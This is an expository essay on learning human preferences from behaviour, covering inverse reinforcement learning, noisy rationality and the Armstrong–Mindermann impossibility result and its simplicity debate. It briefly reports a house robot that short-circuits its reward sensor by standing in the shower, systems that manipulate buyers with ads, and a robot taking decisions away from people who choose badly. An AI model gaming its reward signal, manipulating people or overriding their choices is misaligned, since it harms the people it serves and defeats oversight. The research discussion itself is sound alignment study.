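# Learning human preferences from behaviour: can preferences, beliefs and biases be separated?

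## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all do this, and they face the same difficulty. An act depends on a person's beliefs and mistakes as well as their wants, but the observer sees only the act. Suppose a woman walks across town to a noodle café that has closed. The same walk could have several explanations. She may like the spot by the canal and not care whether the café is open. She may want noodles and wrongly think she can get them. Or she may be walking there out of habit, though she stopped enjoying it long ago.

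In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied a simulated diner who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The diner may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed, or choosing a route carelessly. Each explanation implies different preferences, but all three fit the observed route.

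### Policy, reward and planner

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann posted in December 2017 and published in 2018. A person's *policy* is the full map from situations to their actions. The café-goer's policy covers what she does on an ordinary Tuesday and what she would do in the rain, after reading a notice on the door, or if a rival café opened next to her house. The policy is everything anyone could learn from behaviour, so an observer who had all of it could predict everything she does and would learn nothing more by watching longer.

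A *reward function* gives states and actions numerical scores that represent what the person wants, such as 10 for a bowl of noodles and 0 for a locked door. The *planner* is the function that turns the reward function into the policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. Any planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *decomposition* of it. The café-goer's walk has at least three decompositions. The reward could be for sitting by the canal, with a faultless planner; for noodles, with a planner that uses outdated information; or for staying at home, with a planner that repeats what the person did last Tuesday.

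This scheme doesn't represent beliefs separately. The woman's beliefs about the café's opening hours are part of her planner, along with everything else that shapes how she pursues what she wants. A *bias* is a systematic way in which a person's choices depart from those that best serve their preferences given their beliefs, which is narrower than the everyday sense of a mistake. The woman who thinks the café is open shows no bias, since a hungry person with her information should walk there, but the woman who walks there from habit does.

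A friend of hers would probably realise within seconds that she hasn't heard. The friend would be using *theory of mind*, the human ability to attribute beliefs, wants and errors to others and to oneself. People do this so easily that they may assume a good enough algorithm could find the answer in the behaviour alone.

### Running the planner backwards

Economists have long used a simple approach called revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson. They assume that people choose rationally and infer their preferences from their choices. Computer scientists have a version called *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for optimal behaviour, which is to find, given everything the agent does, the rewards under which nothing else would have been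 better. Psychologists use a similar method called *inverse planning*, in which they infer beliefs and wants by working out which ones would make the observed actions sensible.

All of these methods need a rule that links reward to behaviour. Strict optimality is a brittle rule, because a single slip contradicts it. Many researchers therefore assume that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the three standard models in the field, beside strict optimality and a variant that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. The formula is

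P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take action a now and act as well as possible afterwards. The number β sets how reliably they pick the better option. (Some authors call β a temperature, which can confuse, since here a higher β means less noise.)

If going to the café has a value of 2, staying at home has a value of 1, and β is 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the chance of going out is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If β is 3, the chance rises to 95%. If β is 0, the chance is 50%, whatever the person wants.

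Inference runs the same calculation in reverse. With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value. An observer who sees the woman go out on 73% of evenings and assumes that β is 1 concludes that the café is worth 1 unit more to her than home. An observer who assumes that β is 0.5 concludes from the same evenings that it is worth 2 units more. Even in this simple model, a strong preference combined with careless choosing can produce the same behaviour as a weaker preference combined with careful choosing.

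The larger problem is that the model treats every error as noise. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose the person smokes on nine days out of ten. With β set to 1, the inferred value of smoking is 2.2 units higher than that of abstaining, which is the natural logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds. Changing β changes the size of that gap, but no positive β can reverse it, because in this model people always choose the better of two options more than half the time. The model therefore cannot account for the smoker's wish to quit. As Evans and colleagues point out, such a model may predict the person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. This is a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the model of the person used for inference and how the person actually chooses.

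### Many rewards for one policy

Even if the person is perfectly rational, the reward function is still not fully *identifiable*, that is, recoverable from unlimited data under the stated assumptions. Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions fit any one policy, and Amin and Singh (2016) explained why in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the choice of units. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to the reward in every state, doesn't change the best course of action. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and compare it to the difference between counting in dollars and in cents. They also include the case of an agent that wants nothing. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is equally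 good, so a constant reward fits any record of behaviour. This ambiguity does little harm, because rescaling doesn't change the order of preferences and an observer can usually assume that the agent wants something.

*Experimental* unidentifiability matters more. It arises when the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x gives a reward, or perhaps another square, y, gives a small reward too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. These explanations can be impossible to tell apart in a single maze. An experimenter who can move the walls can distinguish them by making x hard to reach and seeing where the agent goes instead. If the agent goes to y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the experimenter also learns something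 about the relative rewards of x and y.

Amin and Singh proved that this approach can fully identify an agent's preferences, to within a chosen error, if the experimenter can set up any environment. Pairwise choices between states reveal the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the tolerated error. A single environment can reveal much less. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1, the best single-maze estimate that Amin and Singh found was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

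But using more environments to resolve the ambiguity depends on the agent choosing optimally in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and considered an observer who knows neither the reward function nor the planner. They found a further ambiguity that more environments may not remove.

Experiments alone cannot settle what the café-goer wants. Suppose an experimenter sends her a message saying that the café has closed, and she stays at home. To conclude that she had a false belief and wanted noodles, the experimenter must assume that she read the message and believed it, and that her choices follow her beliefs. If she acts from habit, she might have stayed in because the message broke her routine. If she goes out regardless, she may love the canal, have a strong habit, or distrust messages from strangers. However many trials the experimenter runs, each fills in one more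 entry of her policy, but a decomposition that produces the whole policy already accounts for that entry, so no trial can count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Some of the resulting decompositions are absurd. A *degenerate decomposition* fits the behaviour perfectly but puts everything into the planner or everything into the reward function, as if the woman wanted nothing and merely executed a list of movements, or wanted each movement for its own sake.

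New environments need not be informative, but they become so once researchers rule out most planners in advance, as Amin and Singh do. The grounds for ruling them out have to come from something other than the behaviour.

### Looking inside the agent

An obvious reply is to look inside the woman's head instead of watching her from across the street. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* (August 2020) distinguishes levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy, meaning what output it gives for each input. White-box knowledge adds the agent's internal parts and how they connect. *Structured white-box knowledge* also includes what each part means, for instance which one holds beliefs.

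Knowing exactly how an agent works does not settle what it wants. In an earlier forum post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong described an agent whose entire program is known. It keeps pressing button 0. If an onlooker presses a button marked X, the agent switches to button 1, and if the onlooker presses X again, it switches back. The program is consistent with several accounts of what the agent wants. It may want button 0 pressed, in which case X acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing.

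Labels on the parts of an agent's decision process would make it possible to separate its preferences from its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but someone who reads them can tell which Alice wants money, provided the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. In a program, the name is at least some evidence that it does. Brains have no variable names, so someone has to decide which patterns of activity count as estimates and which count as wishes.

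Armstrong and Mindermann grant that watching Alice on other evenings, when she knows Bob's cards, would work in practice for a human Alice, but only because her observers already assume a great deal about people. Armstrong later called these *structural assumptions*, meaning assumptions about preferences, beliefs or biases that observation alone cannot supply. The 2018 paper calls them "normative assumptions", but he changed the term because some of them concern beliefs or how the mind is organised and have little to do with values. His examples include the assumptions that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that red faces and shouting indicate anger. The noisily rational model is itself a very strong structural assumption, because it fixes everything about the planner except the number β.

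### Two scenarios

Everyone who infers preferences has to assume something, and the open question is how much. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that assuming almost nothing fails and that assuming noisy rationality is false of people. They saw a large space to explore between the two, and hoped that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data would be enough to infer preferences. Readers interpreted the result in very different ways. In *Learning human preferences*, a post of 18 August 2020, Armstrong (2020) complained that he kept having trouble explaining what it implied. He wrote that it was neither an irrelevant technicality nor radical scepticism, and then described two possible outcomes, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

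In the optimistic scenario, the algorithm needs only a little help from people. They give it some *labelled examples* (cases marked as showing a preference, a belief or a bias) and a few general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational. The algorithm uses these to form categories close to the human ones. It can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about minds, and use them to isolate what a given person wants.

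In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs, biases and theory of mind are so entangled that an algorithm cannot separate them even with extensive labelled examples. Its categories match the human ones on the labelled cases but diverge from them elsewhere. A more intelligent algorithm would not do better, because in this scenario the categories are neither well defined nor well separated.

### When a bias passes for a preference

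The difference matters because machines already act on inferred preferences. Evans and colleagues mention social networks, which choose stories and advertisements for a person based on past behaviour. A research brief from the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI, 2026) traces the idea of satisfying human preferences through current methods of training AI, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a system's outputs to train it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often assume that people at least roughly maximise expected utility.

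A system built on that assumption has to treat a systematic error as something the person wants, and it will then help the person repeat it. It keeps supplying the smoker with cigarettes and sending the café-goer by taxi to a closed café. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a loop of this kind in advertising: a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy, and concludes that they really like the product. One can measure the damage as *regret*, the value lost, according to a given reward function, by not following the best policy. For the same sales figures, the regret is zero under a reward function that includes a desire for the advertised product, but may be large under one based on what the buyer wanted before the advertisement.

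A system can also make the opposite mistake, taking a real preference for a bias and trying to correct it. If the woman simply likes to sit by the canal on a Tuesday, such a system would keep sending her home. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a robot that aims to give people what they want would have reason to take decisions away from anyone who chooses badly.

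## The impossibility result and the dispute over simplicity

The proof that any reward function fits any policy takes one line. Let π be the café-goer's policy and R be any reward function, such as one that gives her a point for every lamp post she touches. Define a planner p that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, so R fits everything she does and would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), the first version of their paper. They state it for people who always act the same way in the same situation, and so never learn, but it also holds for people who learn or act at random.

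The proof works because a planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, and most such functions do not resemble the workings of a mind. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, considered only six planners in their work on simulated diners, none of them anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann were therefore not surprised that the method inferred preferences well. Even so, some of its conclusions left two possibilities open, such as that the diner either chose very erratically or failed to foresee temptation. The diner's behaviour narrowed down the combinations of planner and reward function but did not determine either one alone.

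### The cost of a wrong guess

It would hardly matter that so many reward functions fit if acting on the wrong one cost little. Suppose a machine watches the woman and then follows some policy on her behalf. Its worst-case regret is its regret under whichever reward function makes that policy look worst. Armstrong and Mindermann give this bound:

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

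To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap, G, between the best and worst achievable totals. Every reward function fits the woman's behaviour, so −R does too. If the machine's policy earns a total of V under R, its regret under R is the best total minus V, and its regret under −R is V minus the worst total. These two regrets add up to G, so at least one of them is G/2 or more, and G is the most regret any policy can incur under any reward function.

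Suppose a machine doesn't know whether going out on a single evening is worth 1 and staying in −1, or the reverse. If it picks one, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in either case, which is the lowest it can guarantee. Turner describes a similar case in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where an agent moves between two states and knows only that one of them carries the reward. Its best plan is to alternate, which loses half the attainable value whichever state has the reward.

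Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the bound earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for a robot with an unreliable reward sensor. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot has no information about how the sensor fails, it cannot determine whether the shower reading is false and the reading for baking cakes true, or the other way round. Every pair of true reward function and fault has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different fault produces the same readings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner takes the place of the fault.

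A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noticed the overlap. After reading their response, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the theorem and advised them to put more emphasis on simplicity, which the reviewer considered the main contribution. That assessment seems right. Everitt and colleagues thought their own result unsurprising, because if every possible fault is allowed, the readings need have no connection to the truth. A worst-case analysis over all reward functions also gives a love of lamp posts the same weight as a love of noodles. An observer who considers some explanations more probable than others can avoid the problem, provided there are grounds for the probabilities.

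### Three absurd explanations that fit

Scientists often reject contrived explanations, usually by preferring simpler ones. Writing some contrived explanations out in full helps us see whether that would work here.

The woman faces two situations, a dry evening and a wet one, and can either go out or stay in. She goes out when it is dry and stays in when it is wet. Suppose her friends would explain this by saying that she enjoys the café in any weather but dreads the rain far more than it would really bother her. We can represent their explanation by scoring the café at 1 and home at 0 in both weathers, and having the planner subtract 2 from the score for going out in the rain before it picks the higher score. On a wet evening, going out then scores −1 and staying in scores 0, so she stays in. This combination of scores and planner is the *intended* decomposition, the one that people would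 judge reasonable.

The *indifferent* planner outputs her policy whatever the reward function is, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. In that case, she goes out when it is dry and stays in when it is wet, but has no preferences.

The *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. On a dry evening, going out scores 1 and staying in scores 0, so she goes out. On a wet evening the scores swap, so she stays in.

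The *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's. On a dry evening, going out scores −1 and staying in scores 0, so the woman goes out. On a wet evening, staying in scores −1 and going out scores 0, so she stays in. On this interpretation, she dislikes everything she does and always fails to avoid it.

The intended decomposition has a negative as well. Its reward function gives the café −1, and its planner flips the sign of every score before doing what the intended planner does. The two changes cancel. (The indifferent decomposition is its own negative, since its planner ignores the scores and minus zero is zero.)

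| Decomposition | Dry: out / in | Wet: out / in | How the planner chooses | What a helper would try to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Higher score, after taking 2 off going out in the rain | The café in all weathers |
| Negative of intended | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Flips every sign, then does the same | Home in all weathers |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Out if dry, in if wet, whatever the scores | Anything at all |
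| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Higher score | What she does already |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Lower score | Home when dry, the café when wet |

All five decompositions make the same predictions about her evenings, so a machine could use any of them to predict her behaviour, but if it tried to help her, it would do something different under each one.

### Simplicity as program length

The usual formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a given object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the digits themselves.

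Ray Solomonoff's standard method for turning program length into a prior probability halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* motivates this rule by assuming that a computer generates the world from a randomly chosen program. If coin tosses determine the bits, a particular n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight without an assumption that the world is simple. This argument may not justify Occam's razor, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) critically examines the claim that it does.

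Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that a simplicity prior can generally get around impossibility results of this type, but not when inferring preferences. The work they cited gives only limited support for the general claim. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter studied the search for the highest point of an unknown function. They found that a simplicity prior gives computable search methods only a constant amount of help, and that expected performance still worsens in proportion to the worst case.

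For preferences, the argument starts from the fact that every decomposition into a planner and a reward function determines the policy π. Any program that outputs the planner and the reward function becomes a program for π once we add one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". No such program can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π.

The degenerate decompositions come close to that minimum because each is the shortest program for π plus a small wrapper. The indifferent planner ignores its input and runs π, and its reward function outputs 0. The greedy planner picks the action with the largest reward, and its reward function runs π and outputs 1 if the action matches. The anti-greedy version adds two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function. The wrappers are the same length for every person, and a few dozen bits is tiny compared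 with a program that reproduces everything a human would do.

The intended decomposition and its negative also differ in description length by a few bits at most, because inserting two minus signs turns either one into the other.

The proof holds for any programming language in which such small operations are short to write. The result surprised Armstrong, who had expected Kolmogorov complexity to help. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, he describes how complexity can move between the planner and the reward function without increasing the total. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of that piece, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it only suggested that regularisation, the practical preference for simple models in machine learning, would fail too.

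### Adding running time

The greedy decomposition is short but seems slow to run. To choose among a hundred actions, the planner needs a hundred scores, each requiring a full run of the policy. A measure of simplicity that also counted running time might therefore rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in Appendix A of their paper. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither helps against the indifferent decomposition, which runs π once and stops. For the greedy decomposition, they let the planner read the source code of the reward function. If the code has the form "output 1 if the action matches π", the planner extracts π and runs it once. Otherwise it works in the normal way. It always gives the same answers as the plain greedy planner, so it is the same function, but when the code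 has that form it takes hardly longer than π alone. The same method works for the anti-greedy version.

They reject two other fixes. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward function, does not help, since each degenerate decomposition has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be comparably complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but an observer could then divide the situations into two groups and use a different one for each. In the café case, the observer might give the woman a reward for going out on dry evenings and a planner that keeps her in on wet ones whatever the reward. This is no longer obviously absurd, because it sounds like someone who enjoys the café when it is dry and has a fixed habit of staying in when it rains.

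### The step without a proof

None of these results establishes how long the intended decomposition is. If it were the shortest, Occam's razor would select it, and the degenerate decompositions would be only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is well above the minimum length. The published paper labels this Conjecture 9 and supports it with qualitative arguments: human rationality is very complicated, people have long tried to explain behaviour in terms of wants and errors without finding a simple algorithm, and the intended decomposition contains more information than the policy.

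Most of the weight falls on the argument about information. For any decomposition one can calculate a *bias function*, which gives, for each situation s, the score of what the person does minus the best score available:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a)

In the café case, the greedy and indifferent decompositions have a bias of 0 on both evenings, and the anti-greedy one has −1 on both. The intended decomposition has 0 on dry evenings and −1 on wet ones. With a real person, the degenerate bias functions stay that simple, while the intended one varies across almost every situation. In Armstrong's example, it has to classify anchoring (letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate) as a bias, but not paying more for better chocolate. A program that yields both the policy and this elaborate function should be longer than one that yields the policy alone. In *Preferences and biases, the information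 argument*, Armstrong summarized the argument by claiming that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, so people have to add the extra information through "normative assumptions".

The 2017 version presented the claim as a theorem but assumed most of the conclusion. It assumed that describing the policy and the bias function together takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant large enough to cover all the wrappers. The NeurIPS reviewer who had noticed the overlap with Everitt and colleagues called this assumption strong and unjustified, and added that C might be so large that the result had little content. The reviewer later found the explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

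A reader of *Preferences and biases* gave another reason to doubt the premise. The reader argued that behaviour contains a great deal of information and that describing someone in terms of beliefs and preferences normally simplifies it, so the description should be shorter. Armstrong replied that "always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. His claim is stronger than the proof, which places the fully rational explanation near the minimum complexity but leaves open whether another explanation is simpler. But the reader's point doesn't vindicate Occam's razor either. If a rough description of the woman is enough, it generates a rough policy, and an observer can build degenerate decompositions from that policy as easily as from the exact one.

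### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his work on AI forecasting, challenged the unproved step. He suggested that the intended decomposition might be the simplest way to generate the policy π. He called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, and it is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The degenerate decompositions all contain a program for π. If the shortest such program is "apply the intended planner to the intended reward function", then each degenerate decomposition contains the intended one plus extra code. A search through programs from shortest to longest would therefore reach the intended decomposition first.

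He then addressed the qualitative arguments. The complexity of the intended decomposition shows little, he argued, because the policy is complicated too, and only the difference in complexity between them matters. The decomposition does contain more information than the policy, but this is true of every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. People have failed to find the decomposition, but he said they have also failed to find the final laws of physics, and few would take that as a reason to give up on Occam's razor in physics.

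Armstrong conceded that the degenerate decompositions had much stronger formal support than the claim about the intended one. He defended the information argument by comparing it to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, intricate one. If both files are as small as they can be, the second must be larger, unless the second picture follows easily from the first. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed the conclusion, since under his hypothesis the second picture does follow easily from the first. Armstrong allowed that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but he said that someone would have to show it, and that nobody had yet found one, which was evidence against it.

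Kokotajlo's reasoning is valid. If the shortest program for the woman's policy consists of a planner and a reward function in recognisable form, a few more lines of code can extract both parts and calculate her bias in every situation. The bias function then adds almost nothing to the program's length, however elaborate it is. It is extra information only if the shortest program lacks those parts, which was the point in dispute.

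The lack of success that Armstrong appeals to is weak evidence. Nobody has the shortest program for any person's policy, so nobody has been able to look for wants and biases inside it.

The hypothesis makes a bold claim about people, though, and Kokotajlo said he didn't believe it. It requires the most compact complete account of someone's behaviour to be divided into what they want and how they pursue it. That account might instead describe how a brain grows and learns, using concepts nobody has yet. Kokotajlo expected better theories of the mind to have many components, and expected people to argue about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. The intended decomposition would then consist of the compact account plus a key stating which components count as wants, and the key would be extra information after all.

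He had a second reason for doubting pure program length. Some simple universe might contain beings who simulate ours and write out a person's policy in giant letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be a very short program for the policy, though a very slow one. He thought a measure that penalised slowness might do better. Armstrong pointed to the result on running time, but that result, like the one on length, shows only that the degenerate decompositions are near the minimum, so the intended one could still be at the minimum under either measure.

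### What ten bits are worth

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "similar" complexity. Two decompositions can be similar in the sense used in the proof and still get very different probabilities under Occam's razor. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a billion bits long, and one decomposition is ten bits longer than another. The difference is only a millionth of one per cent of the program's length, but each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the longer decomposition gets 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the weight of the shorter. If they are the only two candidates, the shorter has 99.9% of the probability.

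This supports Kokotajlo's side of the dispute over the negative of the intended decomposition. Armstrong argued that Occam's razor cannot separate the two because their lengths are so close. Kokotajlo answered that one can add two cancelling changes to any theory in any field, so if the razor could not handle this, it would be useless everywhere. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the razor easily favours the intended decomposition. Even if they added only six, the negative would have only 1/64 of the intended decomposition's weight.

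With weights of 1024 to 1 on R and −R, the expected score of any plan is 1023/1025 of its score under R, so the machine ranks all plans as if it were certain of R. Any weight on R above one half gives the same ranking. If the language happened to make −R one bit shorter than R, −R would have the greater weight, and the machine would work against the person as fully as if it were certain of −R.

The number of rival decompositions also matters. A commenter in the exchange argued that if N decompositions are about equally complex, the chance that the right one is the simplest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo objected that the rivals are mostly the simplest theory with something added, so they shouldn't count equally. He has a point, but 1,024 rivals that are each ten bits longer would together have as much prior weight as the simplest one.

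In ordinary science, a ten-bit penalty on the longer of two theories is easy to overcome, since ten observations that are each twice as probable under that theory cancel it. Between two decompositions of one policy, the penalty is permanent, because both assign the same probability to every act. The choice of programming language is therefore unusually important. A minus sign may take few bits in one language and many in another, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the intended decomposition is exceptionally short. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the standard response to this dependence, that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. But no data can distinguish the two decompositions, so nothing makes the priors converge on which one to favour.

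The proof of similar complexity therefore establishes a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. Which decomposition is simplest depends on a few bits of wrapper code and on the choice of language, so no general theorem about Kolmogorov complexity can guarantee that it is the intended one. Whether the intended decomposition is more complex than the alternatives depends on Conjecture 9.

### Laws and initial conditions

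Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce the history of the world E, so that L(C) = E. This problem has degenerate solutions too. C could be empty, with a single law that E happens, or C could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. Both solutions are about as short as the shortest program for E. He argued that if such examples defeat Occam's razor for preferences, they should also defeat it for physics.

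Armstrong thought the two cases were very different. Physicists want to predict what will happen, which corresponds to finding a person's policy, and with unlimited data and computing power they would be finished. Someone who wants to help the person would still have to work out which preferences lie behind the policy. In another post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation can change the relative probability of the two theories, which doesn't matter in physics because both give the same orbits, but does matter with preferences. A commenter on that post compared two machines. One concludes that someone would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it, and the other concludes that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake.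 Given a suitable account of human error, either conclusion can explain all the same behaviour.

Armstrong made the same distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a thing as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. An account of preferences that works for prediction may not work for someone who wants to satisfy them.

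Kokotajlo replied that physicists want to know what would have happened if things had been different, as well as to make predictions, and for that they need to separate initial conditions from laws. For example, they might ask whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Having no initial conditions and only the law "E happens" implies that nothing would have changed, because E happens regardless. So physicists also use one part of the decomposition without the other, just as a helpful machine uses the reward function without the planner. The analogy holds on this point, and Armstrong's contrast between predicting and helping doesn't refute it.

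A more serious difference is that a law of nature applies again and again, as another commenter noted, whereas a person's planner receives one reward function and produces one policy. The history of the world contains countless cases of one state leading to the next, so a short program can state the law once and apply it to all of them. Physicists can also set up new starting conditions and observe how the same law acts on them. To study the woman's planner in the same way, an experimenter would have to replace her love of noodles with a love of soup, change nothing else, and see what she did. Watching other people who love soup would help only if we assume that their planners resemble hers.

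Simplicity still helps to describe her behaviour, because a liking for noodles accounts for many separate walks, and a short program for her policy would probably use that pattern. But we can't tell from the repetition whether the pattern is a want, a habit or an aversion that she is very bad at acting on.

Kokotajlo gave an example in which simplicity seems to guide judgements about motives. Someone claims to care about the poor but donates only small amounts, publicly, to ineffective charities. One could suppose that the person really cares and excuse each lapse separately, or suppose that they want to look concerned. The second account is simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason. But both accounts already assume an ordinary human planner, and nobody considers that the donor might hate the poor and be bad at harming them. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's observation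 that simplicity helps once normative assumptions are in place. For instance, it is simpler to suppose that most outbursts of rage mean similar things than to interpret each one separately.

### How much people would have to add

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the degenerate decompositions themselves didn't worry him much, because two bits of information would exclude them all: that people have preferences, and that they are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. He was concerned that other decompositions, almost as degenerate, would fit this new information, and that excluding those would take more information still. He argued that by the time someone had excluded them all, they would in effect have written out the intended decomposition by hand.

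A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post thought he was making the problem too hard, because a single test based on everyday behaviour can rule out a huge number of candidate reward functions. That morning the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher can be rejected. Armstrong doubted that a handful of such tests would leave only safe reward functions, and asked to see the tests written out. Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that pursues it effectively, but then noticed that this rule tends to select simple goals that are useful for many purposes, or even the goal of maximising entropy, instead of what the person wants.

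In a footnote to his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong quantified the disagreement by counting the programs that yield the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that yields both the policy and the intended biases. If there are n of them, someone who knows the policy needs log₂(n) further bits to pick out the right one. With 1,024 programs, that is ten bits, or the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The number of such programs roughly doubles with each bit by which the intended decomposition exceeds the minimum length, so people would have to supply roughly as many bits as that excess, which Conjecture 9 does not quantify. A short list of labelled examples could supply a few hundred bits, but nobody could label enough examples to supply billions.

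## The optimistic scenario: a few examples are enough

Optimists think a few labelled examples could be enough because people have already written down much of what behaviour leaves open about a person, in psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. A few hundred bits of labels seem far too few to contain all of this information, but they only have to get a learner to the point where it can understand what it reads. Armstrong compares the labels to a key that unlocks the texts.

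### From labels to texts and back

The process starts with a small set of labels. These might include a story in which a random number sways someone's estimate, marked as an example of bias, and a few general statements, for example that people often fail to think of actions they have never seen before. Armstrong points out that programmers also supply labels when they correct a system's "obvious mistakes", so nobody has to write a list.

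The learner forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias from a few labelled examples. Suppose a man drives to a shop without knowing that it has shut, and a label says he has a false belief. The learner can then guess that a woman who walks to a closed café also has a false belief.

Next it reads the texts. With even a crude idea of false belief, it can recognise one in a novel where a husband waits at the wrong station. It might learn from a psychology paper that people sometimes keep doing things they no longer enjoy, which none of its labels covered. It now has a second explanation for the café-goer's walk and a better category of bias. Both help it understand the next text, including which passages are lies, metaphors or exaggerations. Large language models already train on texts like these, and researchers can test whether the models acquire a theory of mind from them.

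The categories have to keep improving as the learner finds out more about the world. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong warned that things will go "hideously wrong" if a system's model of the world changes while its goals keep their original naive definition.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests an even shorter set of labels. If an AI already understands human concepts, it might be enough to tell the AI to look through a collection of psychology research and treat the research as roughly true. A reader asked whether an intelligent person would arrive at the right assumptions that way. The reply was that they wouldn't, but they would get much closer than other approaches do, and someone might be able to refine the result until it was correct.

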